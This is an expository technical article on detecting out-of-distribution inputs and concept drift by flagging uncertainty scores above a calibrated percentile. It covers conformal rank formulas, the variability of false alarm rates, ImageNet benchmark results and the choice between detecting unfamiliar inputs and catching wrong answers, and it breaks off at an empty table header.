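# Detecting Unfamiliar Inputs and Concept Drift with High-Percentile Uncertainty Thresholds

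## How a percentile of past uncertainty scores becomes an alarm

A machine-learning model returns an answer for every input, whether or not its training covered anything similar. A classifier of handwritten digits will assign some digit to a photograph of a shoe. Engineers therefore often add a monitor to a deployed model, which either lets each answer through or raises an alarm so that a person or a safe fallback can take over. One of the simplest monitors uses an uncertainty score, a number computed for each input that should be higher when the model's answer is less trustworthy. The monitor raises the alarm when this score exceeds a high percentile, commonly the 95th or 99th, of the scores that the model produced on known, normal data.

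Setting such a threshold requires no examples of the problems it should detect. This is its main attraction, and it explains why engineers have tried the same rule on very different problems: out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data, such as an image of an unknown class), adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to make the model err), faults that testers inject into a model, chip or sensor, and concept drift (a loose term for changes in the data over time). The rule is a null-hypothesis test, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) describes detection in those terms. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the same source as the normal data. The monitor rejects it when the score is extreme enough, and the designer chooses how often to tolerate a wrongful rejection.

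### The rule

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. The model first runs on a calibration set of clean, normal inputs and produces an uncertainty score for each one. The threshold is a value near the top of the sorted scores, chosen so that, say, 95% of them lie at or below it. The system then flags every new input whose score exceeds the threshold.

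With 1,000 calibration scores, the 95th percentile is roughly the 950th smallest. Fifty calibration inputs score above it, and about 5% of new normal inputs will too if they resemble the calibration inputs. The monitor's false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of the inputs it should flag that it accepts instead.

Only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, changes the threshold in the same way and leaves every decision unchanged, so the score can be on any scale and need not be a probability. Some designers depart from the plain percentile rule by fitting a smooth curve to the scores and reading the threshold off the curve, or by adding deliberately blurred or darkened copies of known data to the calibration set.

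### What the scores measure

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number per class, with all the numbers adding up to 1. People often read them as probabilities. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for these numbers. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, list the common ways of reducing them to one score. The cheapest uses the maximum softmax probability:

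score = 1 − max pₖ

A second uses all the classes through the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Two further families need several answers to the same input. In Monte Carlo dropout, the engineer runs one network T times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and takes the variance of the answers f₁, …, f_T around their mean f̄:

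variance = (1/T) Σ (fₜ − f̄)²

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement serves as the score. One common measure of disagreement subtracts the average entropy of the members from the entropy of their average answer:

disagreement = H(average of the members' p) − average of the members' H(p)

The same formula works on repeated dropout runs, just as the variance works on an ensemble. Suppose two networks have to tell a handwritten 1 from a 4. The figures below are invented.

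| Input | Probabilities of "1" and "4", first network | Same, second network | 1 − max of the average | Entropy of the average | Variance of the probability of "1" | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 1 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| A scrawl halfway between 1 and 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| The Roman numeral IV | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

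Weiss and Tonella's examples, the scrawl and the Roman numeral, are uncertain for different reasons. Only the writer can say which digit the scrawl was meant to be, so no amount of training would resolve the uncertainty. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the task itself. The numeral IV clearly means four, and a network whose training included Roman numerals would get it right. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge. Variance and disagreement separate the two inputs, while maximum probability and entropy give them the same score.

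In the table, either network alone would give the Roman numeral a score of 0.01, lower than the score of the clear 1. A single softmax network can be badly overconfident on the inputs the alarm is meant to catch, which is Weiss and Tonella's main reservation about softmax scores. Ensembles and dropout help because separately trained or randomly thinned networks tend to make different errors on unfamiliar inputs. Both take more computing time, since dropout needs several runs per input and an ensemble also needs several networks to be trained.

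In principle, then, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs should use an epistemic score. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial on neural networks, epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training data and high outside it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute that this can work as hoped. They argue that being uncertain and being unfamiliar are different properties, and that a method that infers one from the other makes errors that no choice of threshold removes. Better epistemic scores and larger models did not fix the problem in their study. If both networks in the table had called the Roman numeral a 1 with 99% confidence, for instance, their disagreement would have been zero despite the unfamiliar input.

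How much the objection matters depends on what the monitor is used for. An alarm on the ambiguous scrawl is a mistake if the goal is to detect inputs from unknown classes, but a success if the goal is to keep wrong answers out of a larger system.

### Which data should set the threshold

Training data are the most convenient source of calibration scores, but a poor one. Training adjusts a network until its answers on those examples are right and confident, so their uncertainty scores are lower than those of fresh data from the same source. A threshold set at a percentile of the training scores is therefore too low. If the 95th percentile of the training scores is 0.10, and a fifth of fresh normal inputs score above 0.10, the monitor has a false alarm rate of 20% instead of the intended 5%. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates calibrate on held-out data, which come from the same source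 but were not used in training.

A less obvious choice is whether to use held-out inputs that the model gets wrong when setting the threshold. Weiss and Tonella leave them out because they count an alarm as false only if the model would have handled the input correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that allowed false alarms on 10% of the correctly classified images. The monitor then accepted only 80% of normal test images. The model classified 82% of all the test images correctly, and 90% of the accepted ones. Based on these rounded figures, about half of the alarms were on familiar images that the model had got wrong.

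The gap was wider on a set of European traffic signs. A threshold that allowed 1% false alarms among correctly classified signs rejected 11% of all normal signs, while a 99th percentile over all held-out signs would have rejected about 1%. Two monitors that both use a "99th percentile" threshold can therefore differ by a factor of ten in how often they interrupt normal operation. Both choices are valid, but using only correctly classified inputs requires labels for the calibration set and gives a lower threshold when the model's errors come with high uncertainty. Published false alarm rates are comparable only if they are calculated over the same kind of inputs.

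### The rank formula

With few calibration scores, the ordinary percentile is slightly too low, and conformal prediction supplies the correction. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any uncertainty score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. Let n be the number of calibration scores and a the false alarm rate that the designer will tolerate. The threshold is the score with rank

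k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − a))

counting from the smallest, where ceil means rounding up to a whole number.

The limit on false alarms depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new input together would not change their joint distribution. Then, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking. The monitor flags the new input only if its score lands in one of the top n + 1 − k places, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), at most a. The argument assumes nothing else about the model, the score or the shape of the data. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) adds that, without ties among the scores, the average false alarm rate falls short of a by less than 1/(n + 1).

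With 20 calibration scores and a = 0.05, the plain 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, and a new normal input exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The formula gives rank 20, the largest score, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. With 100 scores the two probabilities are 5.9% and 5.0%, and with thousands the difference is negligible. With fewer than 19 scores, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. This is an obstacle for robots with only a few recorded runs. A 99th-percentile alarm requires at least 99 scores.

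Papers differ on whether to correct the percentile. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets its threshold by the corrected rank. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and treats the resulting false alarm level as approximate.

Equivalently, the monitor can compute a conformal p-value for each new input and flag the input if that value is at most a. The p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1), where k is how many of the n calibration scores are at least as high as the new score. If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high, the p-value is 3/100. This form is useful when many inputs need to be judged together.

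Exchangeability is easy to break without noticing. At 30 frames a second, 999 consecutive video frames cover about 33 seconds of driving. Each is nearly a copy of the one before, so together they represent normal conditions much less well than 999 frames from separate journeys. The guarantee is also only an average over all normal inputs, and Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the errors may all fall on one group. If a tenth of a car's normal images come from night driving and every false alarm falls on them, a monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% flags half of all normal night images.

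### What one calibration set delivers

The bound of a on the false alarm rate holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out that a guarantee about many researchers with different data sets may not satisfy any one of them. Some will have drawn a calibration set with unusually low scores, which sets the threshold too low, and their monitors will raise too many false alarms for as long as they keep it.

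The false alarm rate varies between calibration sets, and its exact distribution goes back to Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Let l = floor((n + 1)a), where floor means rounding down. If the scores are independent and continuous, the false alarm rate of a calibration set follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution. The proof, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) sets out briefly, replaces each score with the share of normal inputs that score higher. For random normal inputs, these shares are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The false alarm rate is the threshold's share, so it is the l-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution.

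The mean of the distribution is m = l/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is the square root of m(1 − m)/(n + 2). For a = 0.05:

- With n = 99, l is 5 and the distribution is Beta(5, 95). The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.022.
- With n = 999, l is 50 and the distribution is Beta(50, 950). The mean is again 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.007.

An engineer who has 99 calibration inputs and sets a 5% target should expect a true rate of roughly 3% to 7%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 8% is a little over 9%, and the chance that it exceeds 10% is about one in forty. With 999 inputs, the chance that it exceeds 8% is well under one in a thousand. With smaller sets, the true rate can stray further from the target. In an example by Ramos and colleagues with 30 scores and a 10% target, the true rate exceeds 15% with probability 0.15 and 20% with probability 0.04.

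Higher percentiles need more data because fewer calibration scores (about n × a) lie above the threshold, and the relative spread grows as that number falls. At the 99th percentile, only about ten of 999 scores lie above the threshold, and the standard deviation is 0.003 on a target of 0.01. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration points, a 1% target could quite possibly turn out to be 1.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 points for most purposes, but their reasoning uses a 10% target, and 1,000 seems too few for a 99th-percentile alarm. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) uses the Beta distribution to decide how much calibration data to collect.

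When more calibration data can't be collected, a stricter threshold can make the false-alarm guarantee more reliable. Bates and colleagues inflate the p-values so that the guarantee holds for at least a chosen fraction of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points and a fraction of 90%, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.038. The monitor then flags fewer inputs, both familiar and unfamiliar.

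### The percentile leaves the miss rate open

Every guarantee so far concerns normal inputs. If an engineer replaced the uncertainty score with a random number, the percentile rule would still produce a 5% false alarm rate, but the monitor would miss 95% of unfamiliar inputs because it would flag those at random too. The threshold sets the false alarm rate, but the monitor's ability to detect abnormal inputs depends on how far the score separates them from normal ones, which calibration on normal data cannot measure.

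Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) state formally in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no theoretical guarantee on detection is available without prior information about the possible threats. In their experiments, a monitor used a score computed from the raw outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 10%. It missed 3% of the images from a collection of scenes and 58% of the images from a collection of house numbers, so testing only on the scenes would not have revealed the higher miss rate.

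A designer who has examples of the threat can use their scores to set a threshold that controls the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a camera-based fire alarm that works this way. Ranked scores from one class of inputs limit the error on that class alone, so a threshold set to limit misses does not also limit false alarms. Moving the threshold to lower one error raises the other. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in conformal detectors, where controlling false alarms often weakens detection.

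Even when both rates are known, the usefulness of an alarm depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40%. It flags 60 of the unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so about one in nine alarms is real. A person who has to check every alarm will spend most of that time on normal inputs and may well stop checking.

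AUROC measures how well scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs across all possible thresholds, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It does not change with the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, so it can hide a high share of false alarms when those inputs are rare. For such cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. Weiss and Tonella prefer these measures for the same reason.

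Bates and colleagues target precision directly by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged, which is about 89% in the example. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i/m times the target rate. It then flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets.

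The size of the calibration set limits this procedure too. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be smaller than 0.001. For a batch of 10,000 and a target of 10%, the procedure can flag i inputs only if the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.00001, which is impossible when i is below 100. It therefore flags either at least 100 inputs or none. The example contains only 100 unfamiliar inputs, and the score misses 40 of them even at a 5% false alarm rate, so the procedure usually flags none. An engineer who has a modest calibration set and expects few unfamiliar inputs has to accept false alarms, collect far more normal data, or find a better score.

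### Single inputs, populations and drift

So far the monitor has judged inputs one at a time, but drift is a change in the whole stream of inputs. This month's inputs can differ from last month's even if no single input looks strange. If a monitor with a true false alarm rate of 5% flags 8% of 10,000 inputs, something has almost certainly changed, although nobody can tell which of the 800 flagged inputs are due to the change.

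Detecting drift this way requires knowing the normal alarm rate, and the Beta distribution describes how uncertain that rate is. With 99 calibration scores, a rate of 7% is within one standard deviation of a 5% target, so a month with 7% alarms is not evidence of drift, however many inputs it contains. With 999 scores, 7% is almost three standard deviations above the target.

Pooling p-values has the same problem. Fisher's combination test combines a batch's p-values into one result. Bates and colleagues prove that a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a 20.5% rate when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large. Every p-value in the batch depends on the same calibration scores, so an unrepresentative calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction for this.

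Other population tests compare two whole samples. One is the suitability filter, which Rabanser (2025) summarises in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. It compares signals from the model's outputs on test data with the same signals on a user's unlabelled data, and flags when accuracy has probably fallen by more than an agreed margin.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. This can raise or lower the alarm rate. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that reads MRI scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then deployed where only 5% of patients are infants. If 5% of scans raised an alarm at calibration, all of them from infants, then the monitor flagged one infant in ten. In deployment, its overall alarm rate would then fall to 0.5%, and someone watching only for a rise would miss the shift.

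Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in the right answer for the same input. After a recession, a lender's applicants may have the same salaries and debts as before, but many more of them fail to repay. The uncertainty score depends only on the input and the model, and neither has changed. The scores therefore keep their old distribution, and the alarm rate stays at 5% even as the model's accuracy falls. Detecting the drift requires the true outcomes or some change in the inputs that happens to accompany it.

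## Unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones

The standard test of the percentile rule on images uses a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a large set of labelled photographs. The familiar images are ImageNet photographs the classifier wasn't trained on, and the unfamiliar ones show anything outside the 1,000 classes. The usual measure is FPR95 ("false positive rate at 95% true positive rate"). It is the monitor's miss rate, meaning the share of unfamiliar images it accepts, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold at the 95th percentile of the familiar test images' scores. A perfect score gives an FPR95 of 0%, and a random one gives 95%.

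The "positives" here are familiar images, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that gets through. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of benchmarks, instead treats unfamiliar images as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images that raise false alarms at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar images follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The first version is then 43%, the share of unfamiliar images missed, and the second is 90%, the share of familiar images falsely flagged.

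### Near and far

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the suite, divides unfamiliar images into near sets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, and far sets, which also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, the near sets contain small photographs of other objects, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

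ImageNet's classes are too varied for such a division, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Newer work, such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still uses these groups. The near sets for ImageNet are therefore harder partly because difficulty was used to define them. Near sets are not always harder when the groups are based on content. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.80 on the near sets and 0.78 on the far ones.

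The softmax score, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed for this purpose in 2016, is the field's baseline. Many more elaborate scores have followed, but when Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, none was best everywhere. On a standard ImageNet network, ASH, the best score that needed no retraining, raised the AUROC from the baseline's 0.85 to 0.96 on far sets, but only from 0.76 to 0.78 on near sets. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, ASH's AUROC was 0.75, well below the baseline's 0.88.

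Rozumnyi and colleagues give more recent figures, including miss rates as well as AUROC. They tested eight supervised classifiers with 21 scores each. The results below cover two of these classifiers. ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet-1k, and EVA02-L is a much larger one with extensive pretraining. The groups follow OpenOOD v1.5 for the image sets it includes.

| Unfamiliar images | Group | ResNet-50: miss rate | ResNet-50: AUROC | EVA02-L: miss rate | EVA02-L: AUROC |
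|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 31.4% | 0.938 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 44.9% | 0.919 | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 0.912 | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO (hand-checked objects) | Near | 59.4% | 0.865 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard (similar classes) | Near | 73.1% | 0.783 | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | – | 63.7% | 0.757 | 48.2% | 0.833 |
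| Fi-ImageNet-1k | – | 80.2% | 0.742 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures overstate performance in practice, because each cell gives the best of the 21 scores for that set, whereas an engineer has to choose a score before knowing what inputs will arrive.

The last row is a test set that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a definite class. Annotators found that 655 of these clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet had labelled a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, as an electric ray. More than half of the 655 showed close relatives of the class on the original label. People had already accepted all of these images as examples of known classes, so the set is probably close to a worst case. Even so, 65% is a very high miss rate for the best of 21 scores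 on a strong classifier. The plain softmax score missed 70.5%.

### How a high AUROC hides misses

EVA02-L had a high AUROC of 0.927 on SSB-hard but still missed a third of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. To be detected at this threshold, an unfamiliar image has to score higher than 95% of the familiar images, which is much harder than scoring higher than a typical one.

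Two bell curves with equal spread show how large the gap can be. If their means are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.92, but 36% of the unfamiliar images fall below the threshold, which lies 1.64 standard deviations above the familiar mean. Reducing this miss rate to 5% would require means 3.3 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of 0.99.

Real scores don't follow such regular curves, so the miss rate can't be calculated from the AUROC. EVA02-L's best AUROC was slightly higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on IN1k-OOD, but its best miss rate was 17 percentage points worse. Anyone planning to run a monitor at a fixed percentile therefore needs the miss rate at that percentile.

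### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Some of the apparent misses are images that the test sets wrongly label as unfamiliar, so a monitor is right to accept them. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large industrial image collection, describes two ways this happens in the ImageNet benchmarks. An "unfamiliar" class may overlap with a known one, as hayfield does with hay, or the picture may happen to include a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

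The NINCO researchers checked samples from eleven popular test sets by hand and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object. EVA02-L's average miss rate was 12.2% on these cleaned samples, compared with 22.6% on the full sets. Its miss rate on Textures fell from 21.2% to 9.7%, which helps explain why this far set had looked harder than NINCO. The miss rate on SSB-hard fell less, from 33.1% to 24.0%.

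Label errors among the familiar images matter too. The 655 mislabelled photographs counted as familiar until Rozumnyi and colleagues removed them. EVA02-L's best score flags about 230 of them, which under the old labels would have made up roughly 9% of all false alarms. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a more damaging error, in which a benchmark designates a class as unfamiliar but leaves its images in the data that define normality. The supposedly unfamiliar images can then look more normal than the rest.

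Pretraining can inflate detection results. Many modern classifiers, including EVA02-L, train on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21k, so these networks may have already learned about classes that are meant to be new to them. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that those pretrained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting images from that dataset, while their ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

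Sampling error is a smaller problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) corrected results on the OpenOOD benchmarks using the conformal method, which allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. They first measured false alarm rates with 53 separate calibration sets, each containing 10,000 images of house numbers, and found that the rates closely matched the expected Beta distribution. They then replaced each measured false alarm rate with an upper bound, chosen so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with 99% confidence, and recalculated the AUROC.

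The correction usually lowered AUROC by one to two points on a 100-point scale. For the softmax score on near sets, AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.866 with CIFAR-10 and from 0.833 to 0.819 with a 200-class version of ImageNet. Novello and colleagues point out that this is a large drop in a field where the leading method often wins by a fraction of a point. But the drop is similar for most scores, so the correction lowers reported performance more than it changes the ranking.

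The correction covers only the familiar images. For unfamiliar ones, Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that a set of 655 gives a miss rate accurate to within about four percentage points, at 95% confidence. Both errors are small compared with the variation between test sets, across which the same classifier's miss rate ranges from 1% to 65%.

### Confident strangers and ambiguous acquaintances

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. The network had learned features that separate trucks from cars, and some of those features evidently also occur in pictures of dogs. The task didn't require it to learn how dogs differ from both. The same thing happens in large classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave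 the "striped" images in Textures scores so similar to those of familiar images that detection was close to chance.

Some familiar images rightly get high uncertainty scores. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, but the classifier has to choose one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar images, AUROC fell to about 0.6.

The percentile rule compounds the two problems because the most uncertain 5% of familiar images determine the threshold. A modest number of ambiguous photographs can raise it, and unfamiliar images with middling scores then pass as familiar. Across 14 models and three test sets, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images.

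### Is it the wrong question?

Both failures support Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty measures doubt about which known label fits best, not whether the image is unfamiliar. They make the same objection to scores that measure how far an image's features (the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer) are from those of the training images, because those features are the ones that helped to separate the known classes. In a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and a distance score reached an AUROC of just 0.537.

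To find out how much of the failure lies in the features, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor would not have. Even with the features of the largest model they tested, this detector's AUROC on a difficult near set was below 0.95. They call the remaining gap irreducible, which is a little strong because a non-linear detector might extract more from the same features. The result does show that useful information is hard to extract.

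A second obstacle is choosing the features. Li and colleagues improved the distance score by more than ten points on average by keeping only the combinations of features that best separated a given unfamiliar set. The best combinations for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will appear can't choose the right combinations in advance.

The popular remedies run into similar limits:

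- **Ensembles and other epistemic scores.** With unlimited training data, the uncertainty about the model's parameters shrinks to nothing, but unfamiliar images still exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Training the network to be unsure on sample outliers.** This improved detection on most test sets, but it cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images of known classes, which the network should have handled.
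- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The best evidence against such pessimism comes from vision-language models, which learn from captioned images and can measure how well a picture matches any phrase. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a score called NegLabel, which gives the model names for things outside the known classes. Let K be the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the known class names, and N the same sum over the outside names. As an uncertainty score, NegLabel amounts to

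score = N / (K + N)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the Denison barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb". With only these two names, the score is 0.88. If "Denison barb" is missing and the best outside name has a similarity of 0.25, the score drops below 0.01 and the fish passes as a ray.

Without names for objects outside the known classes, eight vision-language models missed 78% of Fi-ImageNet-1k on average, even with the best of seven scores for each model. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names of the objects in the test set, the average fell to 14%, and the best model missed only 6%. The models' features were therefore good enough to separate these images, but the ordinary scores lacked outside names to compare with the known classes.

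This answers only part of the critique. Li and colleagues' argument is about classifiers trained only on the known classes, and they accept that broad pre-training helps. The 6% also depends on knowing the unfamiliar classes in advance. When a language model proposed 20 close relatives of each known class instead, the average miss rate was 59%. On the iNaturalist plants, the miss rate was 40% with those lists and 1% with a list of general dictionary words far from any known class. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the miss rate was higher with the dictionary list, at 75%, than with the language model's lists. So the designer has to guess whether unfamiliar images will be close to the known classes or far from them, and much of the percentile rule's appeal was that it seemed to avoid such guesses.

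Vision-language models also complicate the idea of unfamiliarity. A model trained on millions of captioned photographs may already recognise a Denison barb, in which case the fish counts as unfamiliar only because it is missing from the list of permitted answers. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) therefore looks for concepts that are still unfamiliar after such training. The 37 models and variants it tested often had difficulty recognising these concepts.

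### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor exists to discard wrong predictions, so it should be judged by how many it discards. They warn that very good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model can't handle it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) applies this idea by judging a monitor on whether it rejects inputs the model gets wrong and accepts those it gets right, wherever the inputs came from.

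For images of unknown classes, flagging unfamiliar images also flags wrong answers, because any answer the classifier gives is wrong. The two aims differ on familiar images that the model misclassifies. EVA02-L misclassifies 8.5% of ImageNet's validation images under the corrected labels. A monitor that flags only 5% of familiar images must miss errors on at least 3.5% of them, which is about 41% of the model's errors, even if every familiar image it flags is misclassified. For ResNet-50, which misclassifies 15.1%, the minimum is 67%. FPR95 ignores these missed errors and counts an alarm on a misclassified familiar image as a false alarm.

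The aims also diverge on unusual images that the model gets right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to aircraft landing, describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, since models often generalise beyond their training data. A car's camera should recognise a pedestrian in fog, and a monitor that rejects every foggy image makes the system less useful without making its answers more accurate. Li and colleagues agree, adding that designers work hard to make a network's output insensitive to such changes, so the output is a poor way to detect them. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a "full-spectrum" test that counts blurred or restyled pictures of known classes as familiar, which proved difficult for every current approach.

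In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a language model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The monitor then accepted about 96% of the sentence pairs in a second collection, based on image captions. Since the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, this is no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar ones. But the second collection poses the same three-way question, and the monitor is right to accept the pairs that the model classifies correctly.

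Judging a monitor by wrong answers also has weaknesses. It requires the correct answer for every test input, and the result depends on which errors the test data contain. It also means the monitor should accept lucky guesses, and a two-class model that cannot interpret an image will still guess right about half the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a criterion that would exclude these guesses. An answer is discarded if the features on which the network's answers normally depend are absent inside the network, however confident the output is. Confusingly, the paper calls this "out of model scope" as well.

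Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, recommend judging monitors by the wrong answers they catch. They still use categories of unfamiliar input, because they recommend testing monitors separately on each threat that a safety analysis identifies. A monitor that catches most errors caused by sensor noise may miss those caused by objects of an unknown class, and a single overall error rate would not show the difference.

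## Choosing the threshold for image classifiers with and without examples of the threat

Benchmarks fix the threshold at the 95th percentile so that researchers can compare scores. An engineer deploying a monitor doesn't need to use 95% and has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to reduce misses. The engineer can pick a tolerable false alarm rate and set the threshold using only normal data, or collect examples of what the monitor should reject and search for the threshold that best separates them from normal inputs. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares the two approaches and points out that a realistic set of invalid inputs may not be available.

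Two large experiments on image classifiers tested these approaches. Both measured how well a monitor rejects the classifier's wrong answers, so in this section a false alarm means rejecting a correct answer and a miss means accepting a wrong one.

### A threshold based only on false alarms

In an ordinary two-class problem such as spam filtering, an engineer can tune the threshold on labelled examples of both classes. Weiss and Tonella argue that this doesn't work for monitors, because the designer usually doesn't know which inputs will cause trouble. Even with some examples, the designer can't assume they cover every condition that will make the model uncertain in use. A threshold that works well for blurred images may be wrong for snow or a dirty lens. Weiss and Tonella conclude that the threshold should depend only on the false alarms in a validation set, which is data held out for making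 design choices.

They tried this on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. For each task, they set thresholds that allowed a false alarm rate of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 on the validation images. They then ran the monitors on normal test images and on corrupted ones, which they had not used to set the thresholds.

Accuracy on the accepted images is not enough to judge the result, because a monitor that accepts a single easy image can reach 100%. Weiss and Tonella therefore combine it with the share of images accepted. For a classifier, their score is the harmonic mean of the two:

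S = 2 / (1/accuracy on accepted images + 1/share accepted)

A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two numbers, so a monitor scores well only if both are high. The table gives the results for the maximum softmax probability with a tolerated rate of 0.1. The ImageNet figures are averages over eight networks.

| Task | Test images | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on accepted images | Share accepted | Combined score | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
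|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
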